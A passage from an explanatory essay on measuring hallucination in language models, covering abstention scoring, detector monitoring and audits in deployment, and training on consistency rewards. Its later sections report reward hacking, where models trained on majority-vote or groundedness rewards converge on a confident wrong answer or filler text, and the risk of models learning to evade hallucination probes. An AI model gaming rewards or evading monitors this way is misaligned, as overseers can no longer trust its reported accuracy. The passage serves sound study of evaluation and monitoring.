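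Kalai and colleagues tested the incentive on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using the 4,326 factual questions in SimpleQA. Each model answered every question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. This reduced errors in all four models but also reduced accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the method. When the prompt stated the reward for abstaining, the method raised every model's score at every penalty, including zero. The result at zero is less striking because it came from a different procedure, in which the model picked the better of its two answers and never abstained.

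The models also fell short of the stated rule. Without the consistency check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so a model that declined every question would have scored higher. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that more than a quarter of the answers a model gave were wrong, although the prompt had told it to answer only when it was more than 75 percent likely to be right. Stating the rule thus reveals overconfidence but doesn't eliminate it. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), which tests stated scoring rules on open models, distinguishes in its title between declining to answer and following the stated threshold.

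Guessing certainly raises expected accuracy, but it is harder to establish that accuracy scoring caused the models to guess. The experiment shows only which scoring rule would favour a more cautious method. GPT-5-mini is a partial counterexample to the causal claim. It scores slightly below the older o4-mini on SimpleQA accuracy because it abstains much more, and OpenAI released it anyway. Developers evidently give up some accuracy to avoid errors, though perhaps less than they would under other scoring rules.

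Other researchers have applied the proposal in different ways. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) scores document-search products with a penalty of 4, which corresponds to 80 percent confidence, but deliberately withholds the rule from them. This measures how cautious the products are when customers use them, whereas an open rubric measures how well a model adjusts its caution on request. *I-CALM* (2026) puts the payoffs in a deployed model's prompt rather than changing benchmarks. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) rewards abstaining during training, and reports that moderate rewards considerably reduced wrong answers without severe losses in performance, particularly in larger models.

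No single penalty suits every use. Kalai and colleagues concede that the ideal penalty would reflect the harm an error does, which varies with the question and the user. They also concede that right, wrong and "I don't know" are crude categories. A penalty of 1 also does little to distinguish useful models from useless ones. On the original AA-Omniscience, a model that declined every question would have scored zero and ranked fourth of 36.

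A score that penalizes errors can also create a perverse incentive. In its Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis gives AA-Omniscience accuracy a weight of 10 percent and the non-hallucination rate (one minus the hallucination rate) a weight of 5 percent. Suppose Claude Fable 5.2 correctly answered an additional 1 percent of the questions, all of which it had previously declined. Its accuracy would rise from 79 to 80 percent, adding 0.10 points to the index. It would still give 12 wrong answers per 100 questions, but the number it failed to answer correctly would fall from 21 to 20. Its hallucination rate would therefore rise from 57 to 60 percent, subtracting 0.14 points. The model would answer more questions correctly, make no new errors and score slightly lower. The net score doesn't have this defect, because it divides by all questions.

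## Watching signals in a deployed system

Suppose the company's detector has flagged about 13.5 percent of answers for months, and this week it flags 17 percent. Chance alone would rarely move the rate by more than 0.7 points with 10,000 answers a week, but it could move the rate by nearly 5 points with 200, and in that case the rise might be random variation.

If the rise is real, at least two explanations fit it equally well:

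| | Before | Errors double | False alarms rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that are wrong | 5% | 10% | 5% |
| Wrong answers flagged | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Right answers flagged | 10% | 10% | 13.7% |
| Flag rate | 13.5% | 17% | 17% |
| Precision | 30% | 47% | 24% |

Higher sensitivity alone can't explain the rise. Even if the detector caught every wrong answer, the flag rate would reach only 14.5 percent.

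Reading 100 randomly chosen flagged answers would usually distinguish the two explanations, because reviewers would find about 47 errors in one case and 24 in the other. But errors can also double without any rise in flags. Suppose a batch of outdated memos adds 500 self-consistent errors, so that one answer in ten is now wrong, and the detector catches none of the new errors. The detector still flags 400 wrong answers, and it now flags 900 right ones. The flag rate falls slightly, to 13 percent, and precision stays almost the same, at 31 percent, so an operator watching both numbers would see nothing unusual.

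### Finding the cause of a change

A change in the flag rate can come from the model, the users' questions, the retrieved documents or the detector. To find out which, an operator has to vary one and hold the others fixed, which requires stored copies of earlier questions, documents, answers and scores.

| Possible cause | Check |
|---|---|
| Detector | Score last month's answers again. If the scores differ, the detector has changed. |
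| Model | Give the old and new models the same questions and documents, and have people label a sample of the answers. |
| Documents | Give the current model the same questions twice, once with last month's documents and once with this month's. |
| Questions | Compare the flag rate within each topic. |

The check on questions matters because a change in topics can change the overall flag rate by itself. Suppose the detector flags 10 percent of answers about meetings and 30 percent of answers about parental leave. If leave questions rise from 17.5 to 35 percent of the total, the overall flag rate rises from 13.5 to 17 percent, although neither topic's rate has changed. The assistant is no worse at either topic, but employees may still be getting more wrong answers if leave questions are harder.

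A detector can also start to fail without anyone editing it. Langfuse's *Hallucination detection for LLM apps*, a guide from a maker of monitoring software, includes a short program that flags any number in an answer that is missing from the supplied text. The program reads "10:00" as two numbers, 10 and 00. If the company's calendar switched to writing "10 a.m.", a correct answer of "10:00" would be flagged because of the 00. The guide warns that reformatted dates can cause false alarms, but accepts them because the program only selects answers for closer review. It also notes that its LLM judge receives only the record to which an operator attaches it. If a software update stopped copying the retrieved documents into that record, the judge could flag well-supported answers because it would have no documents to check them against.

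Scoring last month's answers again would reveal neither fault, because those answers come with complete records and documents in the old format. The operator would also need people to label some of this week's answers.

### Flagged answers and random audits

Reviewing only flagged answers measures precision but cannot find the errors the detector missed. In the 10,000-answer example, reviewers who read all 1,350 flagged answers find 400 errors. They would find the same 400 whether the detector had missed 100 others or 1,600, so the review cannot show whether its sensitivity is 80 percent or 20 percent. If the company retrained the detector on the reviewers' verdicts, the detector could learn to raise fewer false alarms, but it would get no examples of the errors it misses.

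A monitor can miss many hallucinations even when most of its flags are correct. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) built a monitor from probes that find factual details in long answers and score them while the model is writing. They applied it to a version of Gemma 3 12B that they had trained further, and used Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search to grade both flagged and unflagged details. About 85 percent of the flagged details were hallucinations, but the monitor caught only 56 percent of all hallucinated details. A reviewer who saw only the flags would have thought the monitor excellent, because the hallucinations it missed were among the unflagged details. The probe that judges details had earlier scored an AUROC of 0.94 on validation data, where it received details that Gemini had already marked out.

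A random audit of unflagged answers can estimate how many errors the detector missed. If 100 of the 8,650 unflagged answers are wrong, a random sample of 300 will contain three or four errors on average. If the auditors find none, the error rate among unflagged answers could still be as high as about 1 percent (3 divided by 300), or 87 errors. Since the flagged answers contain 400 errors, the detector's sensitivity would then be at least 82 percent. If the auditors find three, the 95 percent interval runs from about 18 to 250 missed errors, and the sensitivity could be from 62 to 96 percent.

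That is imprecise, but it is enough to reveal a large problem. After the outdated memos added 500 hidden errors, about 7 percent of unflagged answers would be wrong, and an audit of 300 unflagged answers would find around 21 errors. The auditors would have to check the answers against the current calendar, because the outdated memos support the wrong answers.

The same audit also makes the estimate of the overall error rate more precise. With 400 answers drawn at random from all traffic, the margin of error is 2.1 percentage points. If reviewers instead read 100 flagged and 300 unflagged answers, and weight each group by its share of traffic, the margin is about 1.6 points.

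Estimating the error rate without weighting the sampled answers gives a badly wrong figure. Langfuse recommends running an LLM judge on every answer that cheaper programs flag, plus a sample of the rest. Suppose a perfect judge reads the 1,350 flagged answers and 5 percent of the others. It finds about 405 errors in some 1,780 answers, or 23 percent. Getting the true rate of 5 percent requires counting each unflagged answer in the sample 20 times.

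For high-stakes uses, Langfuse's guide recommends that people review the answers the judge flags and that their verdicts be used to calibrate the judge. People then never see the errors the judge missed, so the calibration can't account for them. Elsewhere, the guide describes a better design, in which people label a sample of all the judge's verdicts until agreement is stable. Langfuse, a vendor, calls such judges "reliable enough to trend on and to route with", but the guide gives no measured error rates to support this.

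OpenAI compared its ChatGPT grader with people on real traffic and published the results, but the comparison would be more useful for tracking trends if OpenAI repeated it as the model and its users changed. In medicine, Artsi, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, observe that ethical frameworks often don't provide for monitoring after deployment. They cite World Health Organization guidance that recommends continuous monitoring in real use, with incident reports and a way to withdraw a model.

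### Complaints and corrections

Users find some of the errors that a detector misses. If an employee reports that an unflagged answer gave the wrong time, and the calendar confirms it, the operator has found a missed error without an audit. But a user has to notice an error and care enough to report it, so complaints, like flags, are not a random sample.

Suppose the assistant makes 250 errors about meetings and 250 about parental leave. Employees report 20 percent of the meeting errors because they turn up at the wrong time, but only 2 percent of the leave errors because few of them know the leave rules well enough to notice. The company receives 50 complaints about meetings and 5 about leave, although the errors are equally common and a wrong answer about leave may harm an employee far more. Complaints also rise if more people use the assistant or if the company makes the report button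 larger.

Artsi and colleagues describe a study of 100 emergency department visits in which GPT-4, now an old model, wrote the discharge summaries. Hallucinations appeared in 42 percent of the summaries, including specialist follow-ups that nobody had arranged. Patients have no obvious way to tell an invented follow-up from a real one, and Artsi and colleagues note that the confident tone makes such errors hard for busy staff to detect too. A lack of complaints would therefore be weak evidence that the summaries were accurate.

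Corrections can be wrong. An employee who still has the March memo may report 11:00 as an error, so the operator has to verify corrections before using them as labels. Even verified corrections cover only the errors that users notice and report, which may be easier or harder to detect than the rest. If the detector had flagged 25 of 50 confirmed errors, its sensitivity would be about 50 percent for reported errors, but not necessarily for all errors.

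### The tested system and the one people use

An outside test can find errors that an operator's own monitoring misses. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box US elections* (2026) tested what chatbots tell US voters and found that 29 percent of answers to general questions in English were flawed. Of all the answers, 16 percent were only incomplete or unclear, and 12 percent were inaccurate or outdated.

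Figures from such tests describe what voters see only if the tested system is the one they use. Google disputed AlgorithmWatch's investigation of election answers on this ground. According to AlgorithmWatch's *In the run-up to the German federal state elections*, Google said that people normally use Gemini through its app or website, and that the answers AlgorithmWatch got through a developer interface could not have been reproduced there.

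The objection is plausible in principle. A developer interface gives access to a model, and the developer decides what to add. A consumer chatbot may add instructions, web search and special displays. For instance, OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* describes a plan to show ChatGPT users voting information from the organization Democracy Works when they ask about registration or polling places. A tester who sent the same question straight to the model might not see that display.

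Web search matters especially for voting rules, which can change after a model's training ends. When Anthropic tested its models on more than 600 prompts about the midterms, Claude Opus 4.7 searched the web 92 percent of the time and Sonnet 4.6 95 percent. These rates measure how often the models looked for current information, but not how often their answers were right.

To settle a dispute like Google's, someone would need to put the same questions to both interfaces on the same day, record whether a search ran, and have graders label the answers without knowing which interface produced them.

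Outside testers can't always choose the more realistic route. AlgorithmWatch reports in *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections* that barriers to data access greatly restricted its work on chatbots other than Microsoft's Copilot.

If a company tests its assistant without the search program that retrieves memos, the result doesn't apply to the assistant that employees use. Each stored answer therefore needs a record of the model version, instructions and documents used to produce it.

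### When a signal becomes a target

So far the company has only watched its signals. Once it starts optimizing the system for them, they can stop indicating accuracy. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a question, a program gives each a reward, and training adjusts the model's weights to make highly rewarded answers more likely. If the program rewards answers that agree with the majority, nobody has to supply the correct answers.

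Of the ten answers used earlier to compute semantic entropy, six were 10:00, three were 11:00 and one was 9:00. The majority answer is 10:00, so training rewards it and discourages the correct answer, 11:00. If training continues until all ten answers are 10:00, semantic entropy falls from 0.90 to zero, which looks like an improvement, but the share of correct answers also falls, from 30 percent to zero. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) states the general result that, under this reward, the probability of the model's most likely answer to a single question approaches 1, whether or not that answer is right.

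The method often works at first. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math 7B on three collections of mathematics problems. The model produced 32 answers to each problem and was rewarded for each one that matched the majority. Peak accuracy on unseen tests was about double the original model's. On two collections, peak accuracy matched that of training on the true answers. On the third, it came after 400 to 600 steps, at about three-quarters of the level reached with true answers, and accuracy then collapsed.

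Agreement rose sharply just as accuracy fell. The model had learned to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the problem. Someone who monitored only agreement would have seen the best figures of the whole run. Shafayat and colleagues note that a small set of problems with known answers is enough to show when to stop training.

Other experiments were less successful. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026), majority-vote rewards at first improved only models specialized in mathematics. Qwen2.5 3B gained for a while on science questions, then collapsed after 500 steps as it converged on a single output. Rewarding a model's certainty in its own answers led to collapse in every setting. A small Llama model benefited from majority voting after extra training on mathematical text and worked reasoning,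 so the outcome depends heavily on the model's state beforehand.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain why wrong majorities often do little harm. Each training step adds up the adjustments from a batch of questions. In a batch of 100, adjustments that share a direction add up to 100 times a single one, while unrelated adjustments largely cancel, leaving a total of only about 10 times. On mathematics problems, they found that the adjustments from true answers share a direction and the errors from wrong majorities do not. In the first batch for one model, the majority was wrong on 76 problems, yet the combined step still favoured correct answers on 82 percent of them.

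The *Consistent Paths* result considers only one question, so it leaves out this help from other questions. But the help depends on the errors being unrelated. Wilson and colleagues found that the direction of training stayed the same when they reversed up to 30 percent of the true labels at random, but was lost when they reversed the same share by a rule common to all the problems. For this reason, they expect agreement rewards to fail on widespread misconceptions. An assistant that had learned the whole March timetable would probably be such a case, since its wrong majority answers would all match that timetable. Even on mathematics, training on true answers gave better final results than training on agreement rewards.

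Agreement with a source can fail as a target in a simpler way. If the company rewarded its assistant for every claim that the retrieved memo supports, the assistant would learn to answer 10:00 and cite the memo, which would earn it a perfect groundedness score. Selecting for the signal can cause problems even without training. An operator who tries twenty versions of the instructions and keeps the one with the fewest flags may end up with a version that merely produces shorter answers.

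Rewards based on a model's internals have reduced hallucination. Prasad and colleagues used probes to reward their Gemma model for retracting or correcting claims that the monitor had flagged. With the monitor running and the best of 32 attempted corrections chosen each time, the system hallucinated 58 percent less than the original model. Only 10 of those 58 points came from the trained model by itself. Inserting corrections while the model was still writing made the rest of the answer more accurate, which contributed 35 points, and the errors that the corrections resolved contributed the other 13.

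The model could have raised its score by making fewer claims, but without inserted corrections it made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training. Its results on standard tests also barely changed. Prasad and colleagues computed the reward on a frozen copy of the original model to keep the model in training from learning to evade the probes, though they concede that longer training might still teach it to do so. *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026), which trains document-based systems on a reward from attention signals, also keeps its detector frozen. Prasad and colleagues never trained against the probes that monitor for hallucinations, which left those probes as a separate check. The final grades were less independent because Gemini 2.5 Pro, which gave them, had also labelled the probes' training data. A mistake it makes regularly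 could therefore count as an improvement, so Prasad and colleagues audited its labels by hand.
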